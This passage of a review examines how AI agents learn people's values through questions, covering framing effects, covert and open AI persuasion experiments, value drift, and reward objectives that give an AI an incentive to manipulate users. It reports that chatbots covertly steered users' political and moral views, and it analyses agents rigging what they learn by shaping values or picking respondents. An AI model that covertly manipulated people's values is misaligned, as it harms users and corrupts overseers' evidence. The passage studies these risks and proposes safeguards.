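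An agent that pooled these answers and assumed β = 1 would conclude from the first wording that the certain option was worth 0.94 more than the gamble, and from the second that it was worth 1.27 less.

Defaults and order can matter as much. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported in 2003 that 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in and 82% when they had to opt out. With no default, 79% agreed. In a 1948 survey, 36% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist reporters, but 73% said so when they had first been asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American ones. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people would very probably also reveal different preferences when choosing between pairs of items than when ranking the whole list.

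Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested wording in the kind of task that developers use to train AI systems. They showed people pairs of clips from the delivery game and changed only the question. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

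In a second version of the game, the vehicle could jump to random places. In that version, a question meant to make people consider where the vehicle would end up instead moved them significantly towards judging the quality of its decisions. With only nine or ten people per wording, these experiments can't measure the effects precisely, but they do show that the wording of a question can change people's answers in a way its designer didn't intend. The researchers had taught everyone the point values beforehand, so the wording changed people's answers but not the values.

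An agent that reveals its own opinion in a question is also giving advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gave 1,269 people advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgments even when it came without an argument.

### How strongly can AI change opinions?

The largest recent experiments tested AI systems that were trying to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, and rated their agreement again. In the first two of these, AI moved opinions about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved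 them about 8 points, or 10 after practising against the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the change in opinion, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

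In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) reached a similar conclusion by removing one feature at a time from AI conversations about conspiracy theories. The conversations became much less effective only when the AI had to persuade people without facts or arguments. Telling it to inform people rather than persuade them made little difference.

This suggests that a bare question such as "Do you prefer tea or coffee?" will have little effect, because it contains almost no information. A question that comes with a paragraph of background might have a large effect, even if its purpose was only to help. Costello and colleagues also found that one message tailored to a person's beliefs worked about as well as a full conversation. An agent that asks people about their values and reasons collects the information it would need to write such a message.

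In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had a normal chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. In an earlier test, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or slanted in favour of social media.

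| What people experienced | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 |
| An assigned discussion with a slanted chatbot | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments moved support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But more exposure didn't seem to make the covert arguments more effective. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views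 moved no further.

The covert chatbot's tiny effect is only partly reassuring about an agent that asks questions. Such an agent raises the subject itself, so it resembles the assigned discussion more than the covert chatbot. It also records the answer immediately, when any influence is likely to be strongest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An agent that treats the first answer as permanent could keep acting on an opinion that the person held for only a few weeks.

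People may change their answers without changing what they would do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. An agent that learns only from what people say would miss the difference between the two.

### Can questions alone change what people value?

The closest experiment on moral values combined questions with deliberate steering. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again. For four of the eight acts, the chatbot secretly tried to lower ratings above 5 on the nine-point scale and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it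 talked about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

When the chatbot pushed for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it pushed for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though that comparison included only 26 people. Participants found the steering chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they probably didn't notice what it was doing.

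The size of these shifts is uncertain. The steering chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way by chance when people rate something twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Both chatbots ended every reply with an open question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of everything else the steering chatbot said.

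Evidence from human persuaders doesn't suggest that questions are especially powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations in which the human relied mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening were no more persuasive than conversations based on facts. But this comparison groups several techniques together, and the people using them were all trying to persuade.

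Influence may also differ from person to person. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. Moderate people seemed easier to convince, while those with more extreme views sometimes came to hold them more firmly. An agent therefore couldn't correct for its influence by subtracting the same amount from everyone's answers.

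None of these experiments compares people whom an AI only questions about a moral issue with people it leaves alone, so it is still unknown how far a plain question changes a person's values. The best-supported conclusion is that wording can change the answer a person gives, and that an AI can change what she believes by supplying information or arguing.

### Which safeguards work?

Neutral wording is a sensible precaution, though it is hard to know when wording is neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose "Which path do you prefer?" to reduce influence, but their experiments only compare other wordings with this one, so they can't show whether it is itself neutral. A neutral version can still help reveal a problem. In the organ donor experiment, the version with no default showed that the opt-in form caused most of the gap between the opt-in and opt-out results.

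Designers can deal with order effects more directly by asking the question with the options in both orders. Suppose a person would choose A 62% of the time based on preference alone, but she also favours whichever option comes first. She might choose A 82% of the time when it is first and 38% when it is second. If the bias is equally strong in both orders, averaging the log odds from the two recovers the 62%. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses a similar method to measure the preferences of language models, and *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes an AI interviewer that randomised the order of questions and answers in a survey of people.

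Reversing the order of the options doesn't remove a bias that both versions share. The disease question would still bias people towards the certain option if it listed the gamble first but described the outcomes as lives saved. The agent would also have to ask the question in terms of deaths. If the answers conflicted, it should become less certain about the person's values instead of picking one answer.

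Repeating a question doesn't seem to shift answers by itself. For the acts that Teng and colleagues' chatbot didn't discuss, ratings averaged 5.6 at first, 5.5 after the neutral chat and 5.4 two weeks later. But a stable answer can still be biased, and stable averages can hide changes in individual answers.

Costello and colleagues warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, but it remained about as persuasive. Asking people whether the AI seems fair is a poor test of whether it steers them. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality, but people who fail to notice steering would probably do the same. Velez and colleagues' users rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the normal one, but only by 0.12 standard deviations, too small a difference to help any single user.

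If someone else writes the questions, the acting agent can't word them in its own favour, but the other problems remain. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a language model drafted the questions in advance, two researchers chose the best ones, and every option listed a benefit and a drawback. People who answered these questions still checked the recommendations less. The experiment didn't compare these questions with ones written by the assistant, so it can't show how much it helps to have someone else write them.

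Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect covert persuasion by giving a chatbot the same prompts over time and looking for more politicised replies. Auditors could adapt this test for an agent that asks questions by giving it the same decision several times and changing only which answer would make its job easier. If the agent reworded its questions to favour that answer, the auditors would have evidence of steering without knowing what the person really values.

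## What if people's values change while the agent is learning them?

An honest answer to a neutral question can still go out of date. Value drift is any change over time in what a person or group values, whether it comes from age, experience, fashion or the AI itself. Most of the models above treat θ as fixed, so an agent that was told "coffee" in January treats that answer as equally good evidence in June.

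### When does an old answer expire?

A POMDP can represent drift without any new parts, because its transition function can change the hidden state as well as the visible one. The designer specifies D(θ′ | θ), the probability that θ becomes θ′ between one step and the next. Before the agent uses a new answer, it moves its belief forward in time:

b′(θ′) = Σ_θ D(θ′ | θ) · b(θ)

It then applies Bayes' rule as before.

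Suppose the agent in Cake or Death faces the same choice every month, and the right thing to do flips between cake and death with probability 0.05 a month. The companion still answers correctly, and the agent never finds out whether its own acts were right. Just after the answer "cake", the probability that killing is right is zero. After n months without another answer it is:

pₙ = ½ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

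Killing becomes the better choice when this probability passes 1/4, because a correct killing earns three times as much as a correct cake. An agent that cannot ask again therefore bakes for six months and switches to killing in month seven, although the last answer it heard was "cake".

| Months since "cake" | Chance that killing is right | Value of a perfect answer this month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.15 |
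| 2 | 9.5% | 0.285 |
| 3 | 13.6% | 0.41 |
| 6 | 23.4% | 0.70 |
| 7 | 26.1% | 0.74 |

Suppose the agent loses 0.3 points each time it asks again. After the answer "cake", the one-step rule has it ask in month three, when a new answer is first worth more than 0.3 points. After the answer "death", the agent waits until month nine under the same rule. Both answers become less accurate at the same rate, but the agent loses 3 points if it bakes when killing is right and only 1 if it kills when baking is right.

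An agent following the one-step rule asks too late here, because the rule leaves out the value of an answer in later months. With a long future ahead, the best schedule is to ask again two months after the answer "cake" and four months after "death". This schedule averages about 1.82 a month, compared with 1.78 under the one-step rule and 1.5 for an agent that always kills.

An agent that allows for drift should also give less weight to old answers. The assistant that had asked its user about coffee and tea 50 times needed about 50 more answers to notice that her taste had changed. Suppose it instead assumes a 5% chance of a change between one answer and the next, with answers that are still right 80% of the time. However often she says "coffee", it will never be more than about 98% sure, and two replies of "tea" in a row are enough to make tea the likelier preference. But a user who still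 prefers coffee has a 4% chance of giving two wrong replies in a row, and the assistant may then switch to tea even though her preference hasn't changed. The designer has to choose the drift rate. If it is too low, the agent will be slow to notice real changes, and if it is too high, the agent will treat mistaken answers as new preferences.

Many assistants have no drift rate. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that store what they learn about each user as short notes. One version asked a question only if the request was ambiguous and its notes didn't help. The researchers let the assistants learn the tastes of simulated users, changed those tastes, gave the assistants a chance to relearn, and then tested them on new tasks.

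| Assistant | Household tasks done correctly after the change | Shopping tasks done correctly after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the assistant that asked questions only before acting did worse than one with no memory. Its notes made it certain of people's preferences, so it rarely asked and kept serving them things they no longer liked.

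Liang and colleagues also prove that if preferences change and old notes never look ambiguous, an assistant without corrections makes mistakes in proportion to the number of tasks. One that updates after its first mistake makes at most about one mistake per change. The proof covers assistants whose confidence doesn't fade. The monthly Cake or Death agent becomes unsure as time passes, so it asks again even if it hasn't made a mistake. This matters when a mistake would do harm or the user might overlook it.

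Real tastes also tend to shift gradually. *PEARL* (2026) simulates this by blending each affected user's old reward with its opposite over three rounds of training. When three quarters of the users changed, every method's average reward fell sharply until the new preferences settled. In *BECON* (2026), the agent infers the current preferences and safety budget from recent interactions. The physical environment stays the same, which makes the problem easier because the agent doesn't have to work out whether the world or the person has changed.

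### Do people really change their minds that fast?

To set a drift rate, a designer needs to know how often people's values change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people change their answers to a moral question. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

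Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the two patients so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and 404 people gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, people went against their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

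Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then trained a neural network on one session and tested it on later ones. For the 153 people who were in the less stable half on both measures, the network's errors rose significantly over time in three of four tests. The increase was smaller for everyone else.

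Noise alone could produce many of the changed answers. Suppose a woman's values never change, but she picks patient A only 90% of the time because she sometimes misreads the table. Any two of her answers will disagree 18% of the time, whether she gives them ten minutes or ten days apart. If she instead answered without error but sometimes changed her mind between sessions, her answers within a session would always agree. Repeating a case both within and between sessions can therefore help separate slips from slower change. The falling agreement between sessions suggests that some of the change was slow.

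Confusing error with a real change in values would be a serious mistake. If an agent mistook a 10% error rate for a 10% chance of a real change between sessions, and the stakes were those of Cake or Death, it would stop acting on the answer "cake" after four sessions, or about a week.

But slow change isn't necessarily moral change either. Nearly half of the participants belonged to groups that relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they grew tired and stopped reading the whole table, an AI should probably learn from their earlier answers. If they worked out what mattered to them, it should learn from the later ones. Observing more choices won't show which explanation is right if both predict the same choices, as with the owners who feared fire for different reasons.

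The participants who kept using many features are just as hard to interpret. Their views may not have formed yet, or they may have been weighing each case carefully. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

A person can also act against her values for a while without giving them up. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) describe an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during negotiations because her manager told her to. An assistant that updated its estimate of her values from that week's emails would conclude that she had stopped caring about honesty. Tzeng and Dignum argue that AI systems should reason about values over long periods, because people often return to their values after a compromise.

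The kidney study followed people for days, but larger changes may take years. Its participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases, and about two thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions. The results show that a single session is a poor basis for a permanent model of someone's moral views, but they don't give a rate of change that a designer could use.

### When the AI causes the change

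So far θ has changed independently of the AI's actions. If those actions can change θ, the agent can raise its reward without serving anyone better. It would be changing people's values themselves, which it may then learn perfectly, whereas a riggable learning process lets it change what it concludes about those values. The persuasion experiments suggest that AI can shift at least some attitudes.

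*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, defines a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) to model people whose values can change. The DR-MDP keeps the states and actions of an ordinary MDP and adds a set Θ of the person's possible cognitive states, which include beliefs and moods as well as values. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) describes how each action affects both the world and the person. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′).

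Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows θ and how it changes, so any remaining difficulty does not come from uncertainty about what people want.

Their main example concerns Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. Bob judges the two actions differently in each state:

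| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

"Maximise Bob's reward" is ambiguous when Bob's values change, because his earlier and later values disagree. One option is real-time reward, which scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Under real-time reward, influencing Bob therefore scores higher than doing nothing whenever the AI plans at least three steps ahead.

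Another option is initial reward, which scores every step by the values Bob started with. If he starts in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it shows him conspiracy theories forever. If he returned to his natural state by chance, the AI would try to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, because his new values don't count. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

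A third option is to use the values Bob ends up with. These are the totals over ten steps if he starts in his natural state:

| Plan | Real-time reward | Initial reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

These objectives resemble ones that developers already use. A recommender system that learns from clicks collects something like real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Fitting a reward model once and then training a system on it is close to using initial reward. Asking people to rate a conversation afterwards is close to using final reward, which gives the system an incentive to influence Bob even if there is only one step.

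Putting θ into the hidden state of a POMDP doesn't avoid this choice. The monthly Cake or Death agent scored each act by what was right that month, which is real-time reward. This seems harmless if the agent can't affect the monthly flip, but not if it can persuade its companion to value death.

### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation should count. They work out the best policy under each one in five small examples.

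| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each moment | rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | the person at the end | ignores everyone the person was before |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | locks in the starting values |
| Natural shifts | the person as they would have developed without the AI | rules out improving on that development, and can still reward influence |
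| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each moment, if values develop as they would have without the AI | often leaves inaction as the only choice |
| Myopic reward | the person now, with no thought for later steps | makes the AI less capable and still allows quick manipulation |
| Privileged reward | one state that the designer declares correct | requires someone to decide which state that is |
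| ParetoUD | every state the person could reach | often leaves inaction as the only choice |

The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This would permit a tutor whose influence the student would welcome both before and after the lessons. Bob's natural version objects to any exposure to conspiracy theories, so in his case the AI does nothing.

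Under the myopic objective, the system also leaves Bob alone, since the first exposure scores −100. But a system that looks only one step ahead will show people clickbait, which they enjoy briefly, even though it makes them trust its recommendations less afterwards. Looking further ahead lets the system account for that loss of trust, but it also makes slower kinds of manipulation worthwhile.

Each of the eight can therefore reward unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be very useful. The examples show that these failures are possible, but they can't show how often they would happen with real people.

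Carroll and colleagues also argue that no formula of this type can be right in every case. They give an example that is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is on the sofa looking at her phone, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has energy, she wants to be nudged at all times. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, yet a rule that uses only the states, transitions and rewards must treat the two cases alike.

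### Current values, earlier values or considered ones?

Alice, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, has health problems, so she tells her assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that instruction and order a burger.

The argument for following Alice's current values is that she is the one who will eat the burger, and adults may change their minds. An assistant that overruled her would be enforcing wishes she no longer holds. The objection is that an assistant that scores itself by her current wishes can also raise its score by changing them. If it soothes her worries about her health, she will be more satisfied than if it keeps urging her to eat vegetables, and she will sincerely approve.

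A defender of real-time reward could reply that this is acceptable if Bob's reported rewards are accurate. If turning into a conspiracy theorist were that bad for Bob, he would have reported a bigger loss. Over ten steps, a loss of more than 800 for the first exposure would have protected him. But the influenced Bob could then report a bigger gain to cancel it, the natural Bob could report a bigger loss in response, and this could go on forever. Adding up their scores also assumes that a point is worth the same to both of them, and philosophers dispute that assumption even for one person at different times.

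Another worry about following people's current values is that they may be mistaken. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) model society's values as the hidden state of a POMDP in which each step is a century. They trained language models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century to stand in for people of each period. In one task, an AI questions these models and has to keep up with their changing values. They consider this necessary but not enough, because an AI that adopts the values of its century also reinforces that century's moral errors.

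The second task therefore rewards the AI for being close to the values of later centuries. In the third, the AI's outputs are also used to retrain the models that stand in for humans. Both tasks score any later change in values as progress. That may be reasonable for the abolition of slavery, but an AI would get equal credit for predicting a moral decline.

Scoring the AI by people's earlier values seems to give it no reason to change those values, because later changes don't affect the score. People also often want their past decisions to bind them. Alice made her rule because she expected to be tempted. But earlier values can be the worse ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. It keeps encouraging those ways of thinking when he might have begun to question them.

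An AI can still have reason to influence someone even when the values it serves are held fixed. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps pushing because it gives no weight to what he wants now.

The remaining candidate is what a person would endorse on reflection, with good information and a calm mind. This explains why Diana's energetic self seems to deserve more weight than influenced Bob, and it would let values improve without counting every change as an improvement. But those values are hard to find out. Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody ever reaches the ideal states philosophers describe, such as knowing everything relevant, so an agent can't question a person in such a state.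 It has to extrapolate from the answers of ordinary people, which again requires a model of their errors.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give up the search for the one right set of values. They argue that AI will influence what people want whatever designers do, so designers should limit how it does so. People have several layers of preference: passing wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of their identity, and abstract values. In the model, the person's preferences θ and beliefs b change together with the world x:

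(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here a is the AI's action and m is the way the system presents information and asks questions. The AI sees neither θ nor b directly. It maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole course of events, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the total conflict between the layers of preference stays below a set limit.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person, looking back from the end, is not too dissatisfied with what happened.
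- **Bounded influence:** preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI is not expected to make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment:** the less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Kanwal and Tran don't test these constraints, but the examples of Bob and Diana provide a rough check. Like final reward, reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because by the time he looks back he is a conspiracy theorist and approves of everything.

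Bounded influence can protect him. If the distance between his two states is 1 and the baseline is an AI that does nothing, any limit below 1 per step forbids the first exposure. The same limit would forbid the trainer from nudging Diana, unless the designer chose a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, and suggest that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor. The designer then settles the moral question by choosing the baseline, before the AI calculates anything.

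Epistemic integrity separates the two cases better. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. This improves on Carroll and colleagues' example, which did not represent beliefs separately. But somebody has to judge which beliefs are false, and the constraint applies only to facts, so an AI that made its user more selfish without misinforming her would satisfy it.

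As written, the influence limit can also miss some influence, because it compares only the average preferences under the AI's policy with the average under the baseline. A policy that was equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right might leave the average unchanged, and would then count as having no influence. Comparing the full distributions of outcomes would fix this.

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes its test, so in practice it would probably recommend doing nothing. Their own proposal avoids this problem by leaving more to the designer, who must choose the layers, the measures of distance, the limits and the baseline. They accept that these choices are partly moral, and that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

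The person herself could make some of those choices. Carroll and colleagues note that their reward functions can't directly represent a person's opinion about moving from one set of values to another, and suggest that future models allow it. An assistant could then ask Alice, on the day she makes her rule, whether she wants to be able to cancel it and how long the assistant should wait before obeying a cancellation. Her answer would still reflect her values on that day, and she might not accept it later when she is hungry and wants a burger.

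## Whose answers should count, and what if the wrong people are asked?

Alice can decide for herself when her assistant should obey her, but an AI that serves many people also needs to know whose answers count. Another version of Armstrong's Cake or Death puzzle has 100 people like Happy Harry, who answers "Cake!", and one Gory Gertrude, who answers "Death!". Causing deaths is easier for the AI than baking cakes, and the AI chooses whom to ask. It also incubates the next generation of 1,000 people, in whatever mix of Harrys and Gertrudes it chooses, and asks its question only after creating them.

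Making the AI ask someone at random doesn't prevent rigging, because the AI can add people to the population. Today 100 of the 101 people would say "cake", so the AI has a 99% chance of hearing that answer. If it first creates 1,000 Gertrudes, it has a 91% chance of hearing "death". The AI can also rig a majority vote, because if 550 of 1,000 newcomers are Gertrudes and the rest say "cake", "death" wins by 551 votes to 550. The learning process stays riggable as long as the AI can affect who belongs to the population, so the designer has to define who counts in a way that the AI's actions can't change.

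A fixed population still leaves two separate tasks. With N people there are N value parameters, θ₁ to θ_N, and the designer also needs a rule W that turns everyone's scores into one reward:

R(w, a) = W(R(w, a; θ₁), …, R(w, a; θ_N))

Better sampling will improve the agent's estimates of the θs, but no amount of evidence about them settles W, the rule for combining them. If a perfect survey finds that 60% of people want one thing and 40% want the opposite, that result doesn't determine what the agent should do. Asking people which rule they prefer produces another set of conflicting answers.

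### Learning what a population values from those who reply

Suppose 600 of 1,000 people hold view A and 400 hold view B. An agent writes to all of them. A's holders reply 20% of the time and B's holders reply 40% of the time, perhaps because B's holders have more free time. The agent gets 120 replies for A and 160 for B, so A has only 43% of the replies even though 60% of the people hold it.

A larger sample makes the agent more certain of the wrong figure. The usual 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way with 280 replies and about 0.6 points with 28,000, but both ranges are centred on 43%. Answers from a modest owner, or from people who had all read one article, misled the agent in the same way, but here everyone who replied was honest and independent.

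Dividing each side's replies by its reply rate removes the bias, giving 120 ÷ 0.2 = 600 and 160 ÷ 0.4 = 400. But the agent can't compute those rates because it doesn't know which view the people who didn't reply hold. It can usually compute reply rates only for groups it can identify, such as age groups.

Suppose half of the 1,000 people are young. Among the young, 90% hold A and 20% reply. Among the older half, 30% hold A and 40% reply. The agent gets 90 + 60 = 150 replies for A out of 300, or 50%. To weight by age, it divides each group's replies for A by that group's reply rate. This gives 90 ÷ 0.2 + 60 ÷ 0.4 = 600 people out of 1,000, the true 60%.

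Weighting by age works here because, within each age group, people with either view are equally likely to reply. If age makes no difference and people who hold A are half as likely to reply at every age, weighting by age leaves A at 43%. Weighting also can't help if nobody in a group replies. If 1% of a group replies, each answer stands for 100 people, and a few odd answers can swing the result.

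Without some assumption about the 720 people who didn't reply, the agent can conclude only that between 12% and 84% of people hold A. Following up with some of them would help more than writing to more strangers. Suppose the agent picks 72 of the 720 at random and keeps asking until they all answer. About 48 will hold A and 24 will hold B. Each represents ten of the 720, so the estimate for A becomes 120 + 480 = 600. But these people are the hardest to reach, and an agent that subtracts a penalty for each question has a reason to avoid them.

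### Choosing whom to ask, and when

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, make the choice of respondent part of the agent's planning. Their model, the hidden utility bandit, has three parts:

- items, each with a utility that the agent can't see
- "arms", or options, each of which produces a random item with fixed but unknown probabilities
- "teachers", each with a reliability β and a penalty for asking

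At each step, the agent can choose an arm, which shows it an item but not the item's utility, or ask a teacher to compare two randomly chosen items. The teacher answers according to the Boltzmann model. The utilities and probabilities never change, so the problem is a POMDP with a fixed hidden state. The agent solves it approximately by simulating many possible futures, a method Freedman and colleagues call active teacher selection.

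In the main example, a system recommends conferences to a PhD student. Papers about applications are worth 8 to her, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6 to her, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The system therefore has to learn how much more she values application papers than the other kinds.

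A professor who never makes mistakes can't reveal the size of the gap, since she always chooses application papers whether they are worth 6 or 8. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that less reliable teachers are often more informative for this reason. As with tea and coffee, a professor with β = 1 reveals the size of the gap by how often she chooses application papers. But a teacher can also be too unreliable. A professor with β = 0.01 would choose application papers over benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if they were worth 8 and 50.25% of the time if they were worth 6, and even 1,000 answers wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two.

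Freedman and colleagues tested the method on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. The professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Rival agents mixed questions and recommendations at random for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, then always recommended the conference that looked best. Active teacher selection earned the highest average discounted reward and estimated the papers' values most accurately. It asked fewer questions than its rivals at the start but kept asking occasionally. When the agent could choose when to ask but not whom, it recommended all three conferences about equally often and usually failed to find the best one.

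However, the comparison with fixed schedules is biased towards the active method. The rival agents learned from the professor with β = 0.01, who prefers a paper worth 8 to one worth 1 only 52% of the time. The active agent could ask the professor with β = 50, so some of its advantage may come from a better adviser rather than better timing.

A second experiment used the same method to compare COVID-19 vaccines, with a symptom survey and two kinds of medical test as the "teachers". The active agent identified the best vaccine with few tests. An agent that chose vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward because it avoided the penalties for testing, but never learned which vaccine was best.

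### When reliable or convenient people are the wrong people

Active teacher selection assumes that all teachers share one utility function, so any disagreement between them looks like error, and someone with unusual values looks unreliable.

Freedman and colleagues estimate each teacher's reliability from how often that teacher picks the better of the same two items. If the share of correct picks is p, then:

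β × (difference in utility) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A teacher who picks the better item 95% of the time therefore gets about three times the β of one who picks it 73% of the time. A teacher who picks it half the time gets a β of 0. For someone who values the other item more and always picks it, the formula gives a negative β. The model doesn't allow that, so the closest fit is also 0. The agent would treat this person's consistent answers as random and have no reason to ask them again.

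A lower penalty for asking some people can have the same effect. Suppose asking people who hold view A carries a penalty of 2 and asking people who hold view B carries a penalty of 1. If both groups are equally reliable, an agent that believes everyone shares the same values will question only the second group. It will never hear view A, and it will calculate that it lost nothing by leaving the first group out.

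Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of people's reliability could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that the agent might then ask some groups too rarely. They suggest limiting how unevenly the agent spreads its questions and auditing the reliability estimates.

Removing inconsistent respondents can change the answer a great deal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two collections of human feedback. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points. This doesn't show which verdicts were right. The people removed may have been careless, or they may have been undecided about hard questions, as some participants in the kidney study may have been.

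### Who gives feedback to AI systems now?

Published datasets partly show who supplies the feedback. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores AI-generated images by how much people would like them, 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. The paper presents this as an advantage because such people know current fashions. But if half of the eventual users were over 40, a designer would have to count each older annotator about eight times as much as each younger one to match the users' ages.

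Other projects recruit more widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants were told to give their own opinions, whereas annotators often have to follow rules written by someone else. However, they all came from a data-labelling platform. The median person completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so unless the designer adjusts for this, the busiest person counts almost ten times as much as the median one.

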